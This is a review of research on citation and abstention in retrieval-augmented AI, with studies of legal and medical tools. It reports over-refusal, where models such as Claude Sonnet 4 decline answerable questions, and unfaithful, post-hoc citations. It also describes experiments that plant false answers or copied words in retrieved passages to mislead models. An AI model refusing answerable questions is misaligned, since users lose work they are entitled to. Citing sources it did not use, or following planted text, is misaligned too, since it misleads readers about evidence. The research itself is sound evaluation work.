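The simplest way to get more refusals is to ask for them. Xie and colleagues tried this on six of their models, which declined 50.2% of the unanswerable questions by default. An instruction that allowed the model to decline raised this to 60.2%, and examples of good refusals raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9% with the instruction and 69.6% with the examples. The extra refusals are worth this loss at almost any value of *c*, but the models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

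A developer can also enforce abstention from outside the model, with a gate that the model cannot override. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built one from three measurements, each between 0 and 1:

- *A* is the share of three separately generated answers that agree.
- *P* measures how similar the answer remains when the question is rephrased.
- *C* is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text.

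The gate blocks the answer if

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*) / 3

is above 0.55. Hintsanen compared this gate with a plain instruction to abstain, using 50 questions and three old OpenAI models. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave no answers that they should have withheld, but each refused one of the ten answerable questions. The gate refused none of those ten. However, when two sources contradicted each other, it let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer seven times out of ten.

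Conflicting questions can get through because all three measurements in the formula rise with consistency, even when the answer is wrong. A model that picks one of two conflicting sources can repeat its choice every time, in words taken from that source. The lowest values for the conflicting questions that got through were about *A* = 0.67, *P* = 0.46 and *C* = 0.26, which give *S* = 0.54, just under the limit.

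Hintsanen concludes that a system needs both mechanisms. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored 98% with the instruction alone and 98% with both. Only the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, improved, from 94% to 96%, a difference of one question out of 50.

A second test provides stronger evidence for enforcement. Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions with no documents and told them to abstain if they had no evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100, but GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62, and the gate raised this to 100. How reliably a model follows an instruction can change when a developer switches models. Handling an empty search result doesn't require a formula, however, because a program can refuse to answer when there is nothing to cite.

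### When a document supports the wrong answer

Having sufficient context doesn't protect a model against a document that is wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) took passages that answer a question and replaced the answer with a plausible false one. For example, in a passage about the singer of a song, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer". Setiawan then gave three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) the altered passage along with four others that didn't contain the answer.

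When Setiawan removed the answer altogether, models instructed to abstain answered at most 1% of the questions. With the altered passage, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Setiawan also asked the models to reason step by step about whether the text was sufficient, and tried two checks that compare the text with the model's memory.

| Method | Questions answered from a misleading passage | Questions answered from good passages |
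|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Decline if the answer differs from the model's memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Decline if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The two memory checks caught most of the misleading passages, but they also discarded a large share of the questions that the models would otherwise have answered correctly from good passages: 49.8% when comparing answers and 31.0% when checking the passages for contradictions. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools, not as something to deploy.

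Calling the 41.6% a failure to abstain is a little unfair. The instruction told the models to use only the supplied text and to decline if it lacked enough information, but the altered text was sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. A cite-or-abstain system that answered "Anne Archer" would have followed its rule and cited its source correctly. Setiawan planted these errors, but an outdated guideline or a misread table can have the same effect when no one has tampered with the sources.

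Checking documents against what the model learned in training would also defeat the purpose of having documents. If a new guideline lowers a blood pressure target, a model trained before the change will have learned the old target, so the check will block the new, correct one. Keeping the collection accurate and current seems a better defence. If the system detects that two documents in the collection disagree, it can show both without having to determine which is right.

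### Limiting the share of unsupported claims

A system can also abstain on single claims rather than whole answers. *CiteGuard*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 and distinct from the housing-law system CiteGuard-RAG, does this with a filter. The developer chooses a limit, α, and the filter drops claims until the expected share of unsupported claims among those it keeps is no higher than α.

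The filter begins with a score for how well the evidence supports each claim, such as the output of an entailment check. It converts the score into a p-value, which here measures how often an unsupported claim would score at least that well. The usual way to do this, called conformal calibration, requires a set of *n* claims that people have already found to be unsupported. If *k* of them score as high as the new claim or higher, the p-value is

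(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1).

Suppose there are 199 such claims and a new answer contains five claims. The best of the five scores higher than all 199, so its p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. The other four have p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.09 and 0.40.

*CiteGuard* then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which scientists use to limit false discoveries when they test thousands of genes at once. It sorts the *m* p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is no greater than *i*α/*m*, where *i* is its position in the list. It keeps the claim with that p-value and all the claims before it. With five claims and α = 0.10, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The third p-value, 0.03, is within its limit of 0.06, but the fourth, 0.09, exceeds 0.08 and the fifth exceeds 0.10. The system therefore shows three claims with their citations and withholds two.

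This procedure can fail if the errors in different claims are related in certain ways, as they might be when several claims rely on the same passage. *CiteGuard* also offers a stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, which works however the errors are related. It divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, about 2.28 for five claims, and would keep only two claims in this example.

On two standard sets of factual questions, *CiteGuard* reduced the share of unsupported claims from 28–31% before filtering to below 10% after it, at α = 0.10, while keeping 86–92% of the supported claims. If 300 of 1,000 claims lack support and the filter keeps 630 of the 700 supported ones, the 10% limit still allows 70 unsupported claims among the 700 that users see.

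The guarantee is limited in several ways. It holds on average over many uses, so a particular answer can contain more unsupported claims than α suggests. It also applies to the kept claims as a group, so ten claims can meet a 10% limit when nine are almost certain to be supported and one has only a 50% chance. The decision rule for *c* = 9 would reject that last claim. An answer from which the filter has removed everything also counts as having no unsupported claims. Finally, the guarantee covers only support, so it doesn't protect against a source that is wrong, or an answer that becomes misleading because the filter dropped the claim containing an exception.

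Most importantly, the mathematics assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration claims together with later claims would make no statistical difference. A hospital breaks this assumption if it calibrates the filter on questions about heart disease and then uses it in the maternity ward, or if it replaces the language model after calibration.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens then, using a related filter with a different guarantee. With probability at least 1 − α, every claim left in an answer is factual. For each calibration question, the filter finds the lowest cutoff that would remove all the false claims, then picks a cutoff high enough for nearly all the questions. With 50 questions and α = 0.10, this is the 46th lowest of the 50 cutoffs.

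When Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to a different model, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the promised level, especially on mathematics problems. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Including enough false claims in the calibration data restored the promised level, but made the cutoff so strict that far more answers came out empty. The guarantee therefore depends on keeping the calibration data current, which means paying people to label new claims whenever the model, the documents or the users change.

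Other systems use the same mathematics to provide different guarantees. *CiteGuard* limits the unsupported share of what remains, while *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a guard that catches at least a chosen share of the unsupported citations. That guarantee doesn't limit how many good citations the guard flags by mistake. The guard first looks for another passage that supports the claim. If it finds none, it flags the claim but leaves it in the text, which preserves coverage but requires the reader to act on the flag.

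Rushdi, Khan and Akengin show in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* that a strict limit on selective risk can make a system abstain often. They limited this risk directly for quotations from the Qur'an and the Hadith, where a misquotation is a serious matter. Their system compares the outputs of seven model runs and abstains when too many of them disagree. To reach 94% accuracy on the quotations it judged, it had to abstain on 44% of all the quotations.

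### Refusing questions that the documents answer

A system over-abstains when it declines to answer despite having the evidence. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) measured both over-abstention and correct refusals. They wrote 54 questions about invented companies and people, so that no model could answer from memory, and supplied documents containing the answers. They then made 60 unanswerable versions, mostly by removing the relevant documents. The table shows the English results for four of the fifteen models they tested.

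| Model | Answerable questions declined (of 54) | Unanswerable questions handled correctly (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 52 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best record on unanswerable questions, but it handled only two more of them correctly than GPT-5 did and refused 15 more questions that it could have answered. It withheld more than a third of the available answers, which someone choosing the safest model from the right-hand column alone would miss. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than GPT-5 on both counts, so over-abstention can also result from a model being bad at telling whether the answer is there, rather than from caution.

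The numbers are small, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Refusals also varied with language. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 8 of the 54 answerable questions in the original Japanese, compared with 20 in the English version, which Itai and colleagues machine-translated and then corrected. A hospital that serves patients in several languages would have to measure refusals in each one.

Some refusals resulted from how the source material was presented to the model. When Itai and colleagues split large tables into several passages and shuffled them, nearly all the models failed to find the right entry. They often declined to answer, even though every row was there and each passage repeated the column headings. Keeping the table together would address this problem, while lowering the threshold for answering would produce more guesses.

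Over-abstention is also easy to miss once a system is in use, because reviewers usually check only the answers it gives. To estimate how many refusals were mistaken, an organisation has to sample the declined questions and have someone search the documents for the answers.

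## How often do the sources support the answers in law and medicine?

A reader can ask whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, notes that a displayed list of sources often shows only whether they exist, and is not always reliable even on that. Most published error rates measure how often sources fail to support the claims, but studies count errors so differently that the rates are hard to compare. Few studies also test the same model without documents, which is the most direct way to measure how much retrieval helps.

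### Commercial legal tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate legal research in the United States, and both began selling RAG tools in late 2023 and early 2024. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in Westlaw, its legal database. Neither company published evidence for these claims. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of the companies' products and GPT-4, which had to answer from memory.

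The researchers preregistered the study by filing their 202 questions in advance, so they couldn't pick the ones that the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam practice material. Another 70 concerned rules that vary between courts or have changed over time, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grades 85.4% of the time.

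The study defines a hallucination as a false statement or a false claim that a source supports a statement. Suppose a user asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. Answering "yes" and citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* is accurate. Answering "yes" and citing *Miranda v. Arizona* is a hallucination, because the answer is right but the case has nothing to do with marriage. A "yes" without a citation is incomplete, as is a refusal.

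LexisNexis's promise is much narrower, requiring only that each link open a real legal document. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by this standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations.

The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers and gives the approximate share of the remaining ones that were hallucinated.

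| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two is close to comparing one model with and without retrieval. But part of the improvement came from answering less often. Direct answers from Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, so it often gave no answer, yet this low coverage did not bring the low selective risk that it should.

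The comparison may also overstate the tools' advantage over GPT-4. Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. This made its answers easier to compare with the tools' answers, but probably also led to more wrong answers than a prompt that allowed GPT-4 to decline.

#### Real cases that don't support the answer

Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI described a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, that allowed police to search a car when the driver could not produce identification. It cited *People v. Lopez*, which overruled *Arturo D.* Westlaw's tool attributed a rule about fraudulent loans to the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*, which held the opposite. A lawyer who checked only that these cases exist would have found nothing wrong. The *Lopez* citation also fails the test of legal warrant, because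 the rule is no longer law.

Magesh and colleagues compared the retrieved documents with the answers to identify what caused each hallucination, which could have more than one cause. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often because the tool found a useful case but misread it. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

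Westlaw's tool also stated rules from overruled cases without citing any case for them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and suppressed those that Westlaw's database flags as bad law. If so, suppressing the citation left the claim in place and took away the reader's best chance of noticing the problem. A cite-or-abstain system would have to remove the claim as well.

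#### The vendors' objections

Both companies disputed the results, according to *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on the legal research site LLRX. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower rate, but it did not publish them. The first version of the study left out Westlaw's main AI tool. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access and granted it only after that version appeared.

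A fairer objection is that the questions were harder than everyday ones. Magesh and colleagues accept this and don't present 17% to 33% as the rate lawyers would see in ordinary use. They wanted to know whether RAG had solved the problem, as the advertising implied, and difficult questions are a reasonable way to test that. The bigger limitation now is that the percentages no longer describe what LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell. LexisNexis released a newer assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of its assistant, CoCounsel, in August 2025.

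### Unemployment law in fifty states

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026) includes newer commercial tools and a task closer to public administration. Its 1,647 yes-or-no questions are based on an annual comparison of the states' unemployment insurance laws, which lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling. The questions cover matters such as whether a given state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits.

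They tested the fifty-state survey tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis alongside STARA, a research system that some of them had helped build. STARA preserves the structure of each state's code and adds the definitions and cross-references each provision depends on. A language model then judges whether the provision is relevant. In the table, precision is the share of a system's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of true "yes" answers it found.

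| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best standard RAG system from an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the reference answers | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial tools have similar accuracy but err in opposite directions. Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often. On the food stamp question, it wrongly reported that 20 states allow the deduction, often because it had found a real statute on a related subject, either deducting child support or recovering overpaid unemployment benefits. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws it should have found. It also changed its answers to 12 of 24 sampled questions when Afane and colleagues asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

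STARA's corrected score is good evidence for the value of citations. At first, 181 of its "yes" answers appeared to be wrong. Each came with a citation, so Afane and colleagues could read the statutes. They found that STARA was right in 135 of these cases, where the official survey had missed the law. For example, the survey had left out self-employment assistance programmes or the laws authorising them in five states, including California and Washington.

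STARA's 69 wrong "no" answers were harder to investigate because they had no citations to check. A keyword filter, which STARA uses to save computing time, had discarded some provisions before they reached the language model. Other rules exist only in regulations, which STARA did not search in this test.

Comparing 92% with the commercial scores is unfair, because Afane and colleagues corrected the reference answers only for STARA. In a sample of three questions, 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were also correct. Correcting the answers for every tool would credit the commercial tools for such results, but would also count each newly discovered law against any tool that had missed it. STARA still scores 19 points higher than Lexis+ AI on the uncorrected figures.

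Some of that lead comes from conditions that a buyer could not change. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so Afane and colleagues had to cut most of the background from each question. STARA is slow, taking about 3.3 hours to answer one question for all fifty states, or 50 minutes when it runs four tasks at once. The test doesn't include a model working without documents, so it shows how much a retrieval system's design matters but not how much retrieval adds.

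### Why a 1.5% error rate can affect 20% of answers

The commercial studies grade whole answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) also counts individual claims. It analyses eight experimental systems, which pair two search methods with four language models. The search methods are BM25, which ranks passages by shared words, and E5, which ranks them by embeddings. The questions concern the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and a national civil code in French.

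A claim counts as faulty if the evidence contradicts it or doesn't support it. The table gives the GDPR results for five of the systems.

| System | Claims per answer | Faulty claims | Answers with a faulty claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| E5 with GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% |
| E5 with Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% |
| E5 with GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% |
| E5 with Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |

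The first row looks contradictory, but long answers give a small error rate many chances to matter. If each of *m* claims has a probability *q* of being faulty, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ.

With *q* = 0.015 and *m* = 17.9, this is about 24%. The actual figure is a little lower because errors tend to occur together. Of the 30 affected answers, 15 had one faulty claim and the other 15 had two to five.

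Mixtral's claims were faulty three times as often as those of GPT-5 with BM25, but its answers were a third as long, so nearly the same share of answers contained an error. A lawyer who checks every claim would find fewer errors per claim with GPT-5 but would have three times as many claims to check. Someone who acts on the whole answer without checking it has about the same risk of relying on an error with either system. Length probably also contributed to Westlaw's high error rate in the 2024 study, where its answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219.

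#### Unsupported and contradicted claims

With E5 and GPT-5, 36.2% of the GDPR answers contained a claim that the evidence either contradicted or did not support. Only 5.3% contained a contradicted claim, which is wrong if the evidence is right. Most of that system's faults were therefore unsupported claims, which may be true but which a cite-or-abstain rule should remove.

The separation is less clear than it seems. On the civil code, GPT-5 with BM25 made faulty claims in 8.3% of answers by the broad measure and 16.6% by the measure that counts only contradictions. A narrower measure should not give a higher rate, so the two must differ in some other way, perhaps in the text they use as evidence. Experts also did not review the automatic labels. The rates are useful for comparing the systems with one another, but not as exact estimates of legal error.

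Das and colleagues repeated the analysis with 142 questions written by a legal expert and concluded that the main trends held. Llama did remain among the weakest models, but the original civil code questions would have been a poor guide to choosing a system for the new ones. GPT-5 with BM25 did best on the original questions, with faults in 8.3% of answers, but had faults in 33.8% on the new ones. GPT-4 with E5 stayed below 10%.

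#### Questions with a false premise

Some of the expert's questions assumed something untrue. For example, one question in the original set asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the GDPR has no such requirement. On the expert's 26 GDPR questions with false premises, GPT-5 with BM25 gave a faulty claim in 30.8% of answers, compared with 15.6% for general questions. Llama with BM25 gave one in 53.9% of its answers to the false-premise questions. On the civil code, false premises made little difference to how often three of the four GPT systems gave faulty claims.

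Magesh and colleagues found the reverse, with the commercial tools and GPT-4 doing best on questions with a false premise. This is partly because, for these questions alone, they counted a refusal as correct if the tool reported finding no relevant sources. The rule is sensible, because a search for a law that doesn't exist should find nothing. It also suggests that abstention is especially valuable when the user is mistaken, provided that the system reports the empty search and doesn't cite the nearest law it can find.

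### Fabricated citations in court filings

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. By November 2026, courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin and cited in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Most of these decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

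This count provides little evidence about cite-or-abstain systems. When the worldwide total was a little over 400, Afane and colleagues noted that the incidents came largely from consumer chatbots, not legal research platforms. The count also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it includes only the fabrications that a court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings relied on AI.

In a more relevant case from April 2026, *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. In the opinion, quoted by LLRX, the court acknowledged that the brief cited real legal authorities, but the brief also contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The lawyer had left his staff to supervise the AI's work, and the court held that using real authorities "does not absolve him".

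An exact-match check would flag the false quotations, but misleading arguments are much harder to detect. Hicks, who works for Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, explains that its citation lookup can confirm that a case exists but not that the case supports the point. Checking that requires a careful reading of the case, and checking whether a later court has overturned it requires a citator, a database that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. A lawyer who treats a successful lookup as a full check could miss both kinds of error.

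### Do medical sources support the statements?

The best-known test of medical citations is SourceCheckup, an automated system that splits an answer into statements and checks each one against the sources the model cites. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used it on seven models' answers to 800 common medical questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the responses.

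GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but about 30% of its statements still lacked support, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. These failures seem to cluster in certain responses. If 30% of statements failed at random, a response with five statements would have an 83% chance of containing a failure. A reviewer who finds one unsupported statement therefore has good reason to check the rest of that answer closely.

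SourceCheckup uses a language model as the judge. In the 2024 preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. That level of agreement is high enough to show that the problem was large, but the verdict on any particular statement is still quite uncertain.

The models are also old. In Zhang and colleagues' more recent guideline test, though, the best model still left about a fifth of its clinical sentences without full support. That test was stricter because it required a short quotation as support, while SourceCheckup accepts a whole page.

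Neither test shows whether retrieval made the answers more accurate. A model might give the same correct advice with or without a source, or a source might cause it to give a wrong answer.

### The same medical models with and without retrieval

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with and without retrieved passages. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam under both conditions. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows then made 80,482 judgements about the passages, citations and answers.

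They began with a list of the 1,924 facts that adequate answers to the questions would need. A passage counted as relevant if it contained at least part of one of these facts. The search program gave the models the 16 best-matching passages from a collection that includes medical papers, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. Only 21.8% of these passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were.

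The models improved on this only slightly when they chose what to cite. About 41.3% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, as were 43.0% of those that Llama cited. Both models also left many relevant passages uncited. More than a third of Llama's references came from outside the retrieved passages, and when the researchers checked a sample of these, they could not confirm the existence of 77.2%.

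Kim and colleagues measured whether the citations gave a doctor the evidence that matters, so their 41% is not the share of claims that the sources supported. Their study would count a passage as irrelevant if it fully supported a minor claim but contained none of the essential facts. Wu and colleagues instead measured support, and found that the sources supported about 70% of statements.

#### Effects on accuracy

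Retrieval made the answers slightly worse:

- The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors fell from 68% to 62%.
- For Llama, that share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%.
- Both models also gave fewer complete answers, meaning answers that covered every essential fact.

GPT-4o's drop is a net 12 answers out of 200, so part of it may be chance. The annotators also agreed only moderately on what was factual. Still, neither model improved on any overall measure of factuality or completeness for these questions.

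Some errors came directly from the passages. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose but did not examine its safety. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

Most statements with irrelevant citations were still true. GPT-4o's statements were factual 95.2% of the time when the cited passage was irrelevant, compared with 97.1% when it was relevant. The gap was wider for Llama, at 85.3% against 94.0%. With a strong model, an irrelevant citation is therefore a weak sign that a statement is false. A reviewer who rejected every GPT-4o statement with an irrelevant citation would discard about 20 true statements for each false one.

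With the same search program, a strict cite-or-abstain system could give at most 40.7% of the essential facts, because the retrieved passages contained no more than that. GPT-4o covered roughly 60% from memory. The system would also have to decline the 31% of questions for which it had no relevant passage. It could do better only with better search or a better document collection.

#### Better search and stronger models

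Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the retrieval by having each model answer from memory and using that answer as the search query, which finds passages that the question's wording would miss. They also trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval. The exam questions come from five standard medical test sets, and the clinical cases are 1,278 published challenges from the medical journal JAMA.

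| Model | Exams, standard retrieval | Exams, improved retrieval | Cases, standard retrieval | Cases, improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The improved version beat standard retrieval for all nine models in the study, but the two strongest did best with no documents, probably because they already contain most of the knowledge that the exams and published cases test. Relevant passages then add little, while irrelevant ones can still cause errors.

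A hospital with a strong model may still benefit from retrieval, because test questions mostly cover established knowledge. The strongest reason to give a model documents is to supply what it can't have learned in training, namely newer guidelines, the hospital's own protocols and patients' records. But the study shows that a developer can't assume retrieval will improve accuracy and should compare the system with the same model working alone.

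Better accuracy did not guarantee good citations. Even with the improved method, 36.3% of the passages that Llama-3.1-8B cited in a sample of the JAMA cases were irrelevant. Using a model's first answer as the search query can also steer the search towards a mistake. In one case, the model initially suspected parvovirus in a child who had ehrlichiosis, an infection spread by ticks. The search therefore targeted parvovirus and missed the passages that could have corrected the diagnosis.

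### When authoritative sources distract

A source can be reputable and on topic without addressing the claim. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, examined this problem using 1,752 health claims from five collections. Models had to decide whether the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or does not address it. The retrieved evidence came from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

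Retrieval made almost no difference on average across the runs in which models had to write out their evidence. The main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three verdicts equal weight. With retrieval, it fell from 0.394 to 0.385, while accuracy rose from 40.8% to 42.3%. The averages include different numbers of runs, so changes this small mean little.

A simpler experiment shows more clearly that the problem lies in the search. Models that gave only a verdict scored 0.331 with the claim alone, 0.343 with retrieved abstracts and 0.648 with the reference evidence that came with each claim, so they could use good evidence when they had it. But for claims whose source paper Deka and Singh knew, the search returned that paper among its top ten results only 22% of the time.

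The small overall gain hides large differences between the collections:

| Collection | Claims in the test | Score with the claim alone | Score with retrieved abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 105 | 0.118 | 0.502 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 90 | 0.291 | 0.486 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 73 | 0.335 | 0.471 |
| HealthVer (health claims) | 510 | 0.453 | 0.408 |
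| PUBHEALTH (public-health news and misinformation) | 974 | 0.257 | 0.224 |

Retrieval helped with three of the five collections, but the other two contain 85% of the claims. PubMed is well suited to checking claims about studies. Checking a news report or a rumour may require official guidance or an account of what happened, and a PubMed abstract on the same disease can seem to settle the claim when it doesn't. The result for HealthFC is less certain, because older classification models, trained only to choose a verdict, did worse on it with retrieval.

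Deka and Singh also simulated a system that consulted PubMed only for PubMedQA and SciFact. It scored 0.381, compared with 0.343 when the models always used the retrieved abstracts. They chose those two collections based on the test results, so a real system, which would have to recognise the type of claim in advance, would probably gain less. They tested only one search method and one database, and clinical guidelines or public-health agencies might have been better sources for the other claims.

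## Does the model use the sources it cites?

The rates in the last section measure how often a source supports a claim, but a citation also implies that the model took the claim from that source. Wallat and colleagues therefore class citations as self-explanations, noting that the dictionary defines attributing something as explaining it by indicating its cause. If a model recalls a dose from training but cites the drug label, the explanation is false even if the label gives the same dose. A faithful model would attribute the dose to its training or omit the citation.

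Readers can't tell from a citation whether the model used the source. If the system looked up the source only after writing the claim, the source can't have influenced the claim. Otherwise, finding out takes an experiment.

### Moving a citation with a few copied words

Wallat and colleagues devised such an experiment in 2024. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere had trained to write answers with citations, and gave it real questions that Wikipedia can answer. The test has four steps:

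1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them for particular statements.
2. The researchers copy one cited statement, usually only a few words such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a document that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document among its sources.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that statement.

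Because the copied words are not evidence for anything by themselves, Wallat and colleagues took a citation of the altered document as a sign of post-rationalisation, in which the model only matches words. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but never cited it.

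The researchers summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. That figure is the highest of three rates and comes from tests on documents that they had tampered with. It counts only the reruns in which the model repeated its original statement (63% to 70% of reruns). It is therefore not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, and Command R+ could have scored 57% even if it had taken every original answer from the documents it cited.

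### A reproduction with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. Their prompt required exactly one citation at the end of each sentence. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still among its sources.

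They also added a control, because a model might cite the altered document for reasons unrelated to the planted words. The control is the same set of documents without those words, and the effect of planting is the difference between two rates:

Attr = *P*(cite | planted) − *P*(cite | control).

For documents that the model had retrieved but not cited, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and since the model always chose the most probable next word, it would give its original answer again. The control matters more for documents that the answer already cites for another sentence. If one counts any citation of such a document, anywhere in the answer, the rate with nothing planted is 100%, because the researchers chose these documents for being cited. The rate of 79% to 90% after planting therefore does not show that the planted words caused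 the citations.

The table gives the effect for documents that the model retrieved but did not cite. The first column of figures is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The other three are for search agents, which other researchers made by training that model further to search for information and answer questions.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
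| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the base model's rate on the Wikipedia questions at roughly one citation in seven, but the counts add up to 145 of 1,123, which is nearer one in eight. Khan and Bhuyan can't explain why the rate on RAGTruth is so much lower, because RAGTruth differs from the others in both its source texts and the length of its answers. Neither figure can be assumed to apply to a hospital's guidelines.

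The 57% and 14% figures on Natural Questions come from tests with different rules, so the drop does not mean that models have improved. Command R+ could cite several sources for one statement, so the altered document only had to be one of them. Under the one-citation rule, the cartoon had to be cited instead of the Ledger article. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every rerun, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the answer.

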